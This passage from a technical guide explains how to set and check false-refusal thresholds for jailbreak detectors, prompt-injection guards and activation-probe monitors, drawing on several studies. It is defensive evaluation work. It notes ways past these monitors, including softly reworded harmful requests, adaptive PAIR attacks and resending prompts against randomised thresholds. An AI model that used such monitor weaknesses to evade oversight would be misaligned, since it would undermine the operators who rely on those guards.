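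*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) used a version of this procedure on a guard that compares an AI agent's reply with the documents the agent has read. Copied text can mean that the agent is passing on an injected instruction. Xiao had 192 harmless replies and wanted an FPR below 2%, so the guard could flag at most three. Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score. For both models tested, the guard then flagged none of the 192 replies, which is possible only if the four highest scores were equal.

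The guard flagged 15 of 192 new replies to differently worded requests for one model and 69 of 192 for the other. An evaluator who skipped the fifth step would have reported an FPR of 0%.

Xiao also found a simpler mistake in the guard's published results. The error rates for all 21 configurations came from a curve joining the measured points, not from applying the threshold and counting the flags. A point on the line between two measurements may not correspond to any threshold the guard could use. When Xiao counted the flags directly, the FPR changed in 19 configurations, and at least one of the FPR and TPR changed in all 21.

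### An early example

Some jailbreak detectors, such as *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024), are designed to meet a false-refusal budget. The user chooses an acceptable refusal rate for harmless queries, σ, and the detector's threshold is derived from it. The protected model answers each query ten times, and the detector rejects the query if more than half of the answers are refusals. It then estimates how sharply the refusal rate changes when it slightly alters the prompt's numerical representation. The change tends to be sharper for jailbreaks, so the detector also rejects queries for which it exceeds the threshold.

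Hu and colleagues set this threshold so that the two stages together refused at most a fraction σ of a validation set of queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They then tested the detector on 100 other harmless queries and on jailbreaks from six attack methods.

| Protected model | Setting | Harmless queries refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | First stage only | 1.2% | 69.8% |
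| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | σ = 1% | 1.2% | 79.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | σ = 5% | 2.2% | 88.3% |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | First stage only | 0.8% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | σ = 1% | 1.0% | 53.6% |
| Vicuna-7B-V1.5 | σ = 5% | 3.4% | 74.3% |

Because σ covers every refusal, it is close to a budget for the whole system. The first stage has no adjustable threshold and refuses 1.2% of harmless queries on LLaMA-2, so no choice of threshold in the second stage could bring the total below that. Guards that work together also share one budget, so each has to run below it.

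The detector refused less than 5% of harmless queries at σ = 5%, but 100 queries are too few to show whether its true false-refusal rate was below the budget. A detector with a true rate of 5% would flag two or fewer of 100 harmless queries about 12% of the time.

Hu and colleagues also compared Gradient Cuff with Self-Reminder, a system-prompt defense that has no threshold, by setting σ to Self-Reminder's refusal rate on harmless queries. On Vicuna, Self-Reminder refused 3.4% of harmless queries and 47.2% of jailbreaks, while Gradient Cuff refused 2.6% and 66.5%. Gradient Cuff did better on both counts, so the remaining mismatch doesn't affect the ranking. However, they ran Llama Guard at only one setting. On Vicuna, it refused 4.0% of harmless queries and 77.3% of jailbreaks, against 3.4% and 74.3% for Gradient Cuff. Llama Guard refused more of both, so these figures don't show which defense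 is better.

Setting a threshold on harmless queries does not measure how many attacks it will stop. When Hu and colleagues adapted the PAIR attack to their detector and kept σ at 5%, the share of PAIR jailbreaks refused on Vicuna fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

### How far the true rate can stray

The threshold depends on which benign prompts were in the pool. A different 10,000 prompts from the same source would give a slightly different 101st-highest score, and so a slightly different FPR on future traffic. If the prompts are independent and the scores have no ties, the true FPR of a threshold at the (k + 1)th-highest of n scores follows a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. In 95% of draws of the pool, the true FPR is between about 0.8% and 1.2% for 10,000 prompts and a 1% budget, and between about 3% and 9% for 200 prompts and a 5% budget.

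The second range is wide enough to distort a comparison. An evaluator could set two guards to a 5% budget on the same 200 prompts, yet one might actually flag 4% of harmless requests and the other 8%.

The relative error is roughly 1/√k, where k is the number of benign prompts above the threshold. With 100 prompts above the threshold, the error is about 10% of the FPR, and with 10 it is about 30%. Low budgets therefore need large pools. At the 0.05% budget from the opening example, a pool of 10,000 leaves only five prompts above the threshold, and an evaluator would need 200,000 prompts to match the relative precision that 10,000 give at 1%. This is probably one reason papers so often go no lower than 1%, even though a large service might need a much lower rate.

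Bista and colleagues measured the effect by drawing smaller pools from their 2,000 legitimate emails and setting a threshold for a 1% target each time. The average FPR on the test emails was 0.6% at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. The paper also gives a standard deviation of zero for all 2,000, but this doesn't mean that the error had vanished, since there is only one way to draw the full set. They recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

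The fresh data needs to be large too. If a guard's true FPR is exactly 1%, it will usually flag between 4 and 17 of 1,000 new benign prompts, so a realized FPR of 0.5% or 1.6% doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

All of these figures are for independent prompts. If an evaluator makes 10,000 prompts by filling in 200 templates, prompts from the same template tend to get similar scores, and the pool may be little more informative than 200 independent prompts. Xiao therefore resampled whole templates instead of single replies when estimating the uncertainty of the FPR.

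### Guarantees that the budget will hold

Setting the threshold at the empirical quantile gives an FPR near the budget, but the true FPR exceeds the budget about half the time. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* by simulating 1,000 datasets of 1,000 points each and setting the threshold for a 5% target on each one. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%, and averaging over five splits of the data didn't help.

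An operator who has promised not to exceed 1% may want better odds than that. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest benign score, so the guard flags none of the prompts in the pool. Let t be the score that exactly 1% of all harmless requests would exceed. The true FPR is above 1% only if the threshold is below t, which means every prompt in the pool scored below t. Each prompt does so with probability 0.99, so for n independent prompts, the probability that the true FPR exceeds 1% is 0.99^n.

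For any budget α, the chance of exceeding it is (1 − α)^n. Requiring (1 − α)^n ≤ 0.05 gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α).

If a test produces no false refusals, the evaluator needs at least 299 benign prompts to be 95% sure that the false-refusal rate is below a 1% budget. The number rises to 2,995 for a 0.1% budget and 5,990 for 0.05%. Dividing 3 by the budget gives a good approximation.

Cutting at the highest score wastes much of the budget. With 299 prompts, the true FPR would average about 0.3%, and the guard would miss attacks that it could have caught at 1%. Tong and colleagues give a general rule that makes use of larger pools. If the cut leaves m benign prompts above it, the chance that the true FPR exceeds α is at most the chance of getting m or fewer successes in n trials with success rate α:

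Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to m.

The evaluator picks the largest m for which this sum is at most 5%, or whatever risk is acceptable. For a 1% budget the results are:

| Benign pool | Prompts above the empirical quantile | Prompts above the cut for 95% assurance |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 2 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 83 |

A larger pool of prompts lets the guard run closer to its false-refusal budget with the same assurance of not exceeding it. The guard has to run at less than half of the budget with 1,000 prompts, but it can run at about five-sixths of the budget with 10,000.

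Conformal prediction offers a weaker guarantee. For each new request x with score s(x), the guard computes a p-value from the n benign scores:

p(x) = (1 + the number of benign scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1).

The method flags a request x if its p-value p(x) is at most α. If a new harmless request and the n harmless requests in the pool are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely, the new request's score is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. The chance of flagging a harmless request is therefore at most α.

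With 10,000 benign prompts and a 1% budget, the rule flags a request if at most 99 benign scores equal or exceed its own. The request must therefore score above the 100th-highest benign score, which is one place above the empirical 99th percentile.

Conformal prediction therefore barely changes the threshold at this sample size. The FPR averages no more than 1% over all the pools an evaluator might have drawn, but an operator has only one pool, and the threshold set from it has about a 49% chance of giving an FPR above 1%. At a 1% budget, a conformal threshold needs only 99 benign prompts to flag anything. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest score in the pool, and the true FPR still has a 37% chance of exceeding 1%.

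*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which applies conformal methods to jailbreaks, includes a similar caution. Its stated probability is an average over calibration draws and is no longer guaranteed if someone uses the calibration data to select results.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers every threshold at once, so an evaluator can look at all of them before choosing one. With 95% probability, the observed and true FPR differ by at most √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) at every threshold. For 10,000 prompts, this is 1.4 percentage points. Even if the guard flagged none of the 10,000, an evaluator using DKW could only claim that its FPR was below 1.4%, which is too high to confirm that it meets a 1% budget. The bound is loose at low FPRs because it allows the same error at every threshold, and sampling error is about five times larger at a threshold that flags half of the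 prompts than at one that flags 1%.

Here are the three rules and the DKW bound for 10,000 prompts and a 1% budget:

| Rule | Threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical quantile | 101st-highest score | 1.01% | 53% |
| Conformal p-value | 100th-highest score | 1.00% | 49% |
| Neyman-Pearson, 95% | 84th-highest score | 0.84% | under 5% |
| DKW, 95% | no threshold qualifies | | |

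When comparing two guards, using the same rule and the same pool for both matters more than which rule is used. An operator who would be penalized for exceeding the budget should use the Neyman-Pearson rule, because a rule that meets the budget on average over possible pools can still give a threshold that exceeds it on the operator's own pool.

An experiment by Apple researchers shows how much an individual case can differ from the average. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether a model had answered a question correctly. A false positive here is a wrong answer that the probe accepts. The researchers calibrated conformal thresholds for a 30% false-positive target on several sets of questions, then tested them on a set that was not used to train the probes.

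The FPR averaged 25%, which is within the target, but its 80th percentile was 47%. A more conservative version for data from several tasks lowered the average to 9% and the 80th percentile to 23%, but the share of correct answers accepted fell from 56% to 24%. Much of the spread probably comes from the unfamiliar questions, which violate the exchangeability assumption, so sampling error can't be measured separately from these results.

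### Guards with few distinct scores

Bista and colleagues compared ways of setting a 1% threshold on 39,935 emails. Three models scored how suspicious each email looked. The researchers fine-tuned BERT for the task and prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o for a probability.

For each model, they chose three thresholds on a validation set that included 1,705 legitimate emails. The first used the unadjusted scores, and the other two used scores adjusted by temperature scaling and by isotonic regression, which are both methods of probability calibration. They set a fourth, conformal threshold on 2,000 other legitimate emails, and tested all four on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails.

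| Model | Threshold | FPR | Malicious emails caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Validation set | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT | Conformal | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Validation set | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | Validation set | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave identical results to the plain validation threshold for all three models. It converts a score s to sigmoid(logit(s)/T), where T is a positive number fitted to the data. With T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67, but the order stays the same, so a threshold set by rank still flags the same prompts. The default threshold of 0.5 also flags the same prompts after scaling, because a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 for any T.

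Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two scores, but it can make them equal. This may be why it raised BERT's FPR from 0.8% to 1.3% but didn't change the other two models' results.

Claude's false-positive rate fell from 4.0% to 0.8% with the conformal threshold, but conformal prediction can't explain most of that drop. On the same 2,000 emails, the conformal rule would set the threshold at the 20th-highest score and the empirical quantile would set it at the 21st. Claude's output has only 11 distinct scores, so these two thresholds would almost certainly be equal.

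Sampling error in the validation set is also an unlikely explanation. If the true rate were 4%, about 68 of its 1,705 legitimate emails should have scored above the threshold, but meeting the 1% target allows at most 17. The cause may be how the validation rule handled ties, or a difference between the two sets of legitimate emails. The experiment supports using a separate benign pool and a strict rule for ties, but it doesn't show that the conformal formula outperforms an empirical quantile applied with the same care.

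It also shows why some guards can't be matched at a chosen FPR. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, and lowering its threshold by one step raised the FPR from 0.1% to 1.5%, so no threshold gave an FPR near 1%. Bista and colleagues tested additional FPR targets using conformal thresholds. Each cell gives the share of malicious emails caught, with the realized FPR in parentheses.

| Target FPR | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
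|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% (0.1%) | 4.0% (0.0%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 0.5% | 99.2% (0.3%) | 72.9% (0.2%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 1% | 99.5% (0.6%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 56.4% (0.1%) |
| 5% | 99.9% (5.2%) | 87.5% (0.8%) | 88.7% (1.5%) |

GPT-4o catches far more jailbreaks than Claude at a target FPR of 0.1%, far fewer at 1% and slightly more at 5%. But at the 1% target Claude's realized FPR is eight times GPT-4o's, and at 5% GPT-4o's is about twice Claude's. Two guards with the same target can therefore have different false-refusal rates, which is another reason to report the realized FPR. BERT is easier to compare because it catches more than either of the others at a realized FPR of 0.1%, so it also beats them at the slightly higher rates where they catch 87.5% and 88.7%.

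One remedy is finer scores. Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o with some randomness and averaged three runs, which produced 105 distinct scores instead of 33 for a single such run. The share of malicious emails caught at the 1% target rose from 28.5% to 73.2%, while the FPR stayed at about 0.5%. This method takes three model calls per email.

Another remedy is to break ties at random, so that the guard flags only some of the emails that share a borderline score. This raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0% at an FPR of 1.1%, but 17.2% of its decisions depended on a random number. Random tie-breaking may be tolerable for spam, but it is a poor choice against jailbreaks because an attacker can resend the same prompt until it gets through. Kramár and colleagues prefer deterministic thresholds for this reason.

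### When to set the threshold again

A threshold applies only to the exact version of the guard it was set for. After any change to the model or its instructions, Bista and colleagues advise collecting new legitimate examples, scoring them and recomputing the threshold before putting the guard back into service.

Activation probes need particular care because their inputs come from the model they protect, so an update to that model can change their scores even when the probe itself is unchanged. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports cases in which the FPR fell by more than half after LoRA fine-tuning, a way to retrain a model with relatively little compute. A guard whose FPR drops this way is running below its false-refusal budget and is probably missing attacks that it could catch within that budget.

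A threshold's FPR can also change when the guard stays the same but its users change. Tehabsim and colleagues point out that a threshold that meets the false-refusal budget on curated benign prompts may have a very different FPR on real conversations.

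## Which benign prompts to calibrate on

A false-refusal rate depends on the harmless prompts used to measure it. Two evaluators can calibrate the same guard to a 1% false-positive rate (FPR) and get very different thresholds if one uses cleanly written instructions and the other uses chat logs. Most evaluators choose from four kinds of benign prompt sets.

| Pool | Examples | What it stands for | Main weakness |
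|---|---|---|---|
| Curated instructions | Dolly | Clear, well-formed tasks | Ordinary users write differently |
| Public chat logs | WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ToxicChat | What people type into a public chatbot | Some prompts are real attacks |
| A provider's own traffic | Logs of a live service | The requests the guard will face | Outsiders can't use or check it |
| Borderline prompts | XSTest, OR-Bench | Harmless requests that look harmful | Nobody knows how common they are in real use |

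Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers, as training data for chatbots. WildChat contains a million conversations with ChatGPT, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million with various models on Chatbot Arena and a related demo site. ToxicChat is a smaller set of prompts from users of a public chatbot, with the toxic ones labeled. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words (for example, a question about how to kill a Python process) and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench is a much larger set of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which its developers generated with language models.

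A provider's own traffic most closely matches what its guard will face, because it has the same users, languages and subjects. Anthropic has measured refusals on its production traffic as well as on WildChat. But other researchers can't repeat a comparison that depends on private logs. The logs may also reflect the defenses already in place, since people who keep getting refused tend to rephrase their requests or leave.

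### Real attacks among the benign prompts

People send real jailbreaks to public chatbots and to live services. An evaluator who treats every logged prompt as harmless therefore measures the flag rate and not the FPR. If π is again the share of prompts that are attacks,

flag rate = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR.

Suppose a log of 10,000 prompts contains 50 attacks, and an evaluator sets two guards to flag 100 prompts each, believing that this gives both an FPR of 1%. Guard A flags 45 attacks and 55 harmless prompts, so its FPR is 55 out of 9,950, or 0.55%. Guard B flags 10 attacks and 90 harmless prompts, so its FPR is 0.90%. The better guard is held to a lower FPR because more of its 100 flags go to attacks.

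*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* tested an extreme version of this problem on activation probes. The researchers set thresholds at a 1% FPR on 1,000 prompts after replacing some with the harmful prompts each probe scored highest. With ten such prompts, the probes caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. The 1% FPR allowed ten flags, and the ten harmful prompts used them all, which pushed the threshold above the scores of nearly all attacks. Attacks in an ordinary chat log won't all be the ones a guard scores highest, so the effect there should be milder.

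Filtering out suspicious prompts creates the opposite error, because the harmless prompts most likely to cause false refusals are also the ones a filter is most likely to discard. Suppose a filter removes all 50 attacks from the log above, along with 300 harmless prompts that contain worrying words. The evaluator sets a guard to flag 1% of the remaining 9,650 prompts, or 96. If the guard would also flag 100 of the 300 harmless prompts removed, its true FPR is 196 out of 9,950, or about 2%, twice the 1% target.

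Benign prompt pools are often filtered for toxic or unsafe content. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) drops WildChat conversations flagged as toxic, and *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) excludes chats that contain unsafe keywords. A guard that reacts to the same keywords as the filter will have a lower false-refusal rate on the filtered pool than on benign prompts in general.

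A more reliable method is to label by hand only the prompts that affect the threshold. With a 1% false-refusal budget and 10,000 logged prompts, a reviewer reads down from the highest-scoring prompt, setting aside real attacks, until they have found about 100 harmless prompts. The score of the next harmless prompt becomes the threshold. If the log contains 50 attacks, the reviewer reads about 150 prompts at most. To compare two guards, the reviewer can merge the guards' lists of high-scoring prompts and label them without knowing which guard flagged each one.

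### From written instructions to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how well thresholds transfer from curated instructions to chat logs. They tested five detectors on four openly available chat models. The first was a linear activation probe. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of known benign and malicious prompts. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's loss would change if its weights changed. HiddenDetect uses activations related to refusal. The fifth detector, windowed perplexity, measures the perplexity of the text one stretch at a time.

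For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 Dolly prompts. They then ran the detectors on 500 benign prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK's FPR stayed close to 5% on held-out Dolly prompts, at least on Llama-2. The table shows the share of benign ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged at the same thresholds.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
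|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK flagged between 2.3 and 5.4 times as many prompts as the budget allowed. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%, although HiddenDetect on Llama-3 did so only slightly, at 5.2%.

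With only 200 calibration prompts, some overshoot is likely by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if only chance were involved, the FPR would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases. Sixteen of the 20 figures in the table are higher than that, and most of these excesses remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

To control for pool size, they also calibrated MTK on random subsets of ToxicChat as small as the Dolly set. Its FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the gap came from the kind of prompt rather than the number. Real attacks in WildChat don't seem to explain the gap either, since removing prompts with explicit signs of jailbreaking changed the results very little. This check can't detect subtler attacks, though, and WildChat's benign labels come from automatic moderation.

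Part of the cause is that MTK and the linear probe use Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text. New Dolly prompts resemble those examples and get low scores, so the threshold is low and messages from real users exceed it more often. But windowed perplexity uses no such examples and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat. Real messages probably also contain more fragments, typing errors and pasted text than instructions written for a dataset.

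The choice of pool also changes which detector looks best. On Llama-2, these are the average detection rates over twelve families of attack:

| Detector | Threshold from Dolly | Threshold from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% |

With thresholds calibrated on Dolly, MTK leads and GradSafe is 19 points behind. But at those thresholds, MTK flags 23.6% of ToxicChat prompts and GradSafe flags 7.8%, so their false-refusal rates match on Dolly but differ widely on real messages. With thresholds calibrated on ToxicChat, MTK flags 5.4% of new ToxicChat prompts and GradSafe flags 4.4%, and MTK falls to third. This order is based on averages, and results differ widely between attack families, so it isn't a general ranking.

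Thresholds from ToxicChat transferred better to WildChat, and the reverse, than thresholds from Dolly did to either. Neither transfer was exact.

### Two chat logs compared

Karne compared two chat logs at a stricter budget, using seven monitors: four text guards, two activation probes, and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, then built a second pool from LMSYS-Chat-1M with the same filters.

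With thresholds set on WildChat, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of the LMSYS pool. When Karne set the thresholds on LMSYS instead, the monitors flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. So two papers could both report results "at 1% FPR" even if one paper's guards would flag several times as many of the same benign prompts as the other's.

The stricter thresholds let through many more attacks. Karne used 344 harmful requests that Google's Gemma-4-31B refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. The table shows how many of these requests got past each monitor in a wording that the model answered.

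| Monitor | 1% on WildChat | 1% on LMSYS |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

Qwen3Guard drops from third place to a tie for last, while Latent Guard rises from fifth to third. The change at the top is less certain because nearly all of gpt-oss-safeguard's high scores are crowded just below 1, and it gave a different verdict on 17% to 25% of requests when Karne ran it again. Karne's main finding, that the monitors more often catch requests the model would refuse anyway, held with both pools.

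The experiment doesn't show why the LMSYS prompts get higher scores. About 79% of the LMSYS pool is in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat pool, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers where the dataset's creators removed personal details. Chatbot Arena also attracts people who want to test models, so more real attacks may have survived the filters. If so, the 2.0% to 3.6% includes some correct flags, and the gap in true FPR is smaller than it appears.

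Neither pool is right for every service. If an operator's users resemble neither group, the two results give a rough idea of how far off the threshold could be. A comparison is more convincing if the same guard leads on both pools, as WildGuard does against Qwen3Guard.

### A threshold with no benign data behind it

Some developers set a threshold to reach a chosen detection rate, without controlling the FPR. Mishra and colleagues describe a guard that scores a whole conversation by how far it drifts from its opening topic, how much sensitive information accumulates and how compliant the model becomes. They set its threshold to catch 90% of the gradual attacks in CoSafe, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots. At that threshold, the guard flagged all 120 benign conversations sampled from ShareGPT, a collection of chats that ChatGPT users shared.

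The benchmark had no harmless conversations to calibrate on. Its gradual attacks all had three user messages, while the conversations it counted as negatives had only one, and many of those were direct attacks. A conversation with one message can't drift, so the negatives scored almost zero and a threshold of just 0.018 separated the two groups. Nearly any real conversation with more than one user message will exceed that threshold.

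Mishra and colleagues then compared the attacks with harmless chats of the same length. A random attack had only about an 8% chance of scoring above a random harmless chat, so the guard mostly ranked them in the wrong order. A better threshold couldn't have fixed this, but an evaluator who had first set the threshold on harmless chats would have seen immediately that the guard caught almost no attacks.

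Setting the threshold on benign chats did help a later guard, a small neural network trained on similar features. With a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks in a synthetic benchmark, the network flagged 80% of 1,000 ShareGPT chats. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold on those chats instead, it flagged at most 1% of them and caught 64% of the attacks. They report perfect detection with no false flags for another version of the network, but its published detection rate rises from 90% to 100% when the threshold goes up. Raising the threshold can't increase detection on a fixed set of attacks, so at least one of those two rates must be wrong.

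### Ordinary prompts and borderline prompts

A defense can have a much higher false refusal rate on borderline prompts than on ordinary ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tests defenses for diffusion language models, which start with a masked answer and fill in the words over several passes. Its detector, ReFuse, combines a score from the model's activations on the prompt with a score from those at the still-empty answer positions. The paper measures refusals by LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, on ordinary tests of reasoning, maths and coding, and separately on the borderline prompts in XSTest.

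| Defense | Average attack success | Refusals on ordinary tests | Refusals on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 0.00% | 12.22% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.41% | 0.93% | 20.56% |
| RPO | 43.46% | 0.19% | 28.33% |
| ReFuse | 3.31% | 0.74% | 15.56% |

A paper could truthfully report ReFuse's false refusal rate as under 1% or over 15%, depending on the benign prompts used. The undefended model already refuses 12.22% of XSTest prompts, so ReFuse adds only 3.3 percentage points. The percentages fit a test of 180 prompts, which would make the difference six prompts. ReFuse also raised XSTest refusals from 10.00% to 15.56% on a newer version of LLaDA and from 28.33% to 33.33% on Dream-7B. Refusals rose on all three models, so the increase is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

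The choice of benign prompts also changes how the defenses rank. RPO, which adds an optimized string of text to the prompt, causes fewer refusals than ReFuse on the ordinary tests but nearly twice as many on XSTest.

Matching guards by how often they flag ordinary traffic doesn't remove this difference. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard in several ways, resetting the threshold each time to flag 1% of WildChat prompts. The variants below differ in their training data. Detection is the share of softly worded harmful requests that each variant catches, out of 105 that the model answers.

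| Training data | Detection | FPR, ordinary prompts | FPR, the same prompts worded indirectly | FPR, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 23.8% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt | 97.8% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 88.9% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
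| As above, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 87.6% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

All five guards flag between 0.6% and 1.4% of ordinary prompts. The third guard has the highest detection rate, but it flags 16.1% of harmless requests when their wording is indirect, because all of the indirect text in its training data was harmful. A comparison at a 1% false-refusal rate on WildChat alone would have ranked it first without revealing this problem.

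Calibrating on ordinary traffic gives the FPR a practical meaning. If the calibration prompts resemble those the service receives, an FPR of 1% means that the guard blocks about one harmless request in a hundred. Ordinary prompts are also plentiful, so an evaluator can set a threshold for a very low FPR with reasonable precision.

A 5% false-refusal rate on XSTest might correspond to almost any share of real requests, because researchers wrote its prompts to provoke refusals. XSTest is also so small that limiting false refusals to 1% of its 250 prompts allows only two flags, and the third-highest score determines the threshold. And because borderline prompts resemble attacks, a strict limit on them would probably push the threshold high enough to miss many attacks. Karne's fine-tuning results suggest how severe this could be. Adding 1,350 harmless OR-Bench prompts to the second variant's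 training data cut its detection rate from 42.2% to 3.5%, because the guard learned to treat indirect wording as safe. Karne changed the training data and not the threshold, but the result shows how similar borderline prompts and attacks can look to a guard.

The labels on borderline prompts are also more debatable. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench and two similar collections, had a model paraphrase each one five times, and kept about 10,000 prompts that got a middling score, between 0.30 and 0.70, on a combination of automatic safety classifiers. These scores can't establish that a request is harmless, so a few of the refusals counted as false in the paper may be justified.

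Anonto and colleagues tested nine models, whose refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B. A guard can only add to the model's refusals, so a complete system that uses Llama 2 13B cannot be matched at a false-refusal rate below 62.2% on these prompts. The exact figure depends on the safety instructions that Anonto and colleagues added to every prompt.

Borderline prompts are useful because they show whether a guard can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones on the same subject. A guard can stay under a low false-refusal limit on WildChat just by flagging alarming words, since few ordinary messages contain them. Nurses, novelists, security staff and others who use those words would then get most of the false refusals.

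An evaluator can set a false-refusal budget for each pool, for example 1% on ordinary prompts and 5% on XSTest, then find the threshold that meets each budget. Using the higher of the two thresholds satisfies both. The budget for borderline prompts should be looser, partly because these requests are rarer and partly because a very low rate can't be measured reliably on a small set. Kramár and colleagues made a similar judgment for Google's probes, weighting false flags on ordinary requests 25 times as heavily as false flags on security questions that look like attacks.

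The original Qwen3Guard and the last variant in the table meet both budgets without any change, and the variant catches 87.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 23.8% for the original. The third and fourth guards would need higher thresholds to meet the XSTest budget. They might still beat the last variant, depending on how many attacks they missed at those thresholds. Using two budgets instead of one reduces the chance that a guard comes out ahead because its false refusals fall on prompts that nobody counted.

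### Languages and user groups

An average over a pool can hide large differences between its users. Suppose a guard flags 0.3% of harmless English prompts and 1.6% of harmless prompts in other languages. On a pool that is 46% English, like Karne's WildChat sample, the guard's overall FPR is 1.0%. On a pool that is 79% English, it is less than 0.6%. To reach 1% on the more English pool, the evaluator would lower the threshold, and speakers of other languages would get more false refusals.

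The mix of languages can also affect detection. Karne's harmful requests were all in English, but more than half of the WildChat pool was in other languages. If a guard gives unusually high scores to harmless text in languages it handles poorly, those prompts account for many of the allowed false refusals and raise the threshold that English attacks must exceed. Karne didn't report error rates by language, so the size of this effect is unknown.

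A small group of users barely affects the overall false-refusal rate, even if many of its requests are refused. The models in *Defensive Refusal Bias* refused 12.2% of requests from people defending computer systems. If such people sent 1% of a service's harmless requests, refusing them at that rate would add only about 0.12 percentage points to the overall rate. The service could stay under a 1% limit while refusing about one in eight requests from this group.

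Evaluators should report the FPR for each widely used language and for any group the service expects to serve, alongside the overall FPR. Each group needs at least 299 prompts to confirm a 1% budget with 95% confidence. An operator could also set a separate threshold for each language, since software can detect the language from the text. Separate thresholds for professions are riskier, because an attacker can claim to be a nurse or a security researcher.

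### When to calibrate again

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* also measured how much the FPR at a fixed threshold changes when developers replace the protected model. The researchers trained linear probes on one version of a model, set a threshold at a 1% FPR, and ran the same probes at that threshold on a later version. They did this for 16 pairs of public models and used two datasets for two of the pairs, for 18 tests in total.

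In the first nine tests, mostly updates from a base model to its instruction-following version, the FPR at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, which covered later releases and training steps of models that mostly already followed instructions, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also used different data and prompt formats, so the results don't establish that one kind of update is safer than the other. Two of the updates had especially large effects:

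| Update | FPR before | FPR after | Harmful prompts caught before | Harmful prompts caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 1.01% | 15.12% | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | about 1% | about 0.06% | 73.8% | 36.5% |

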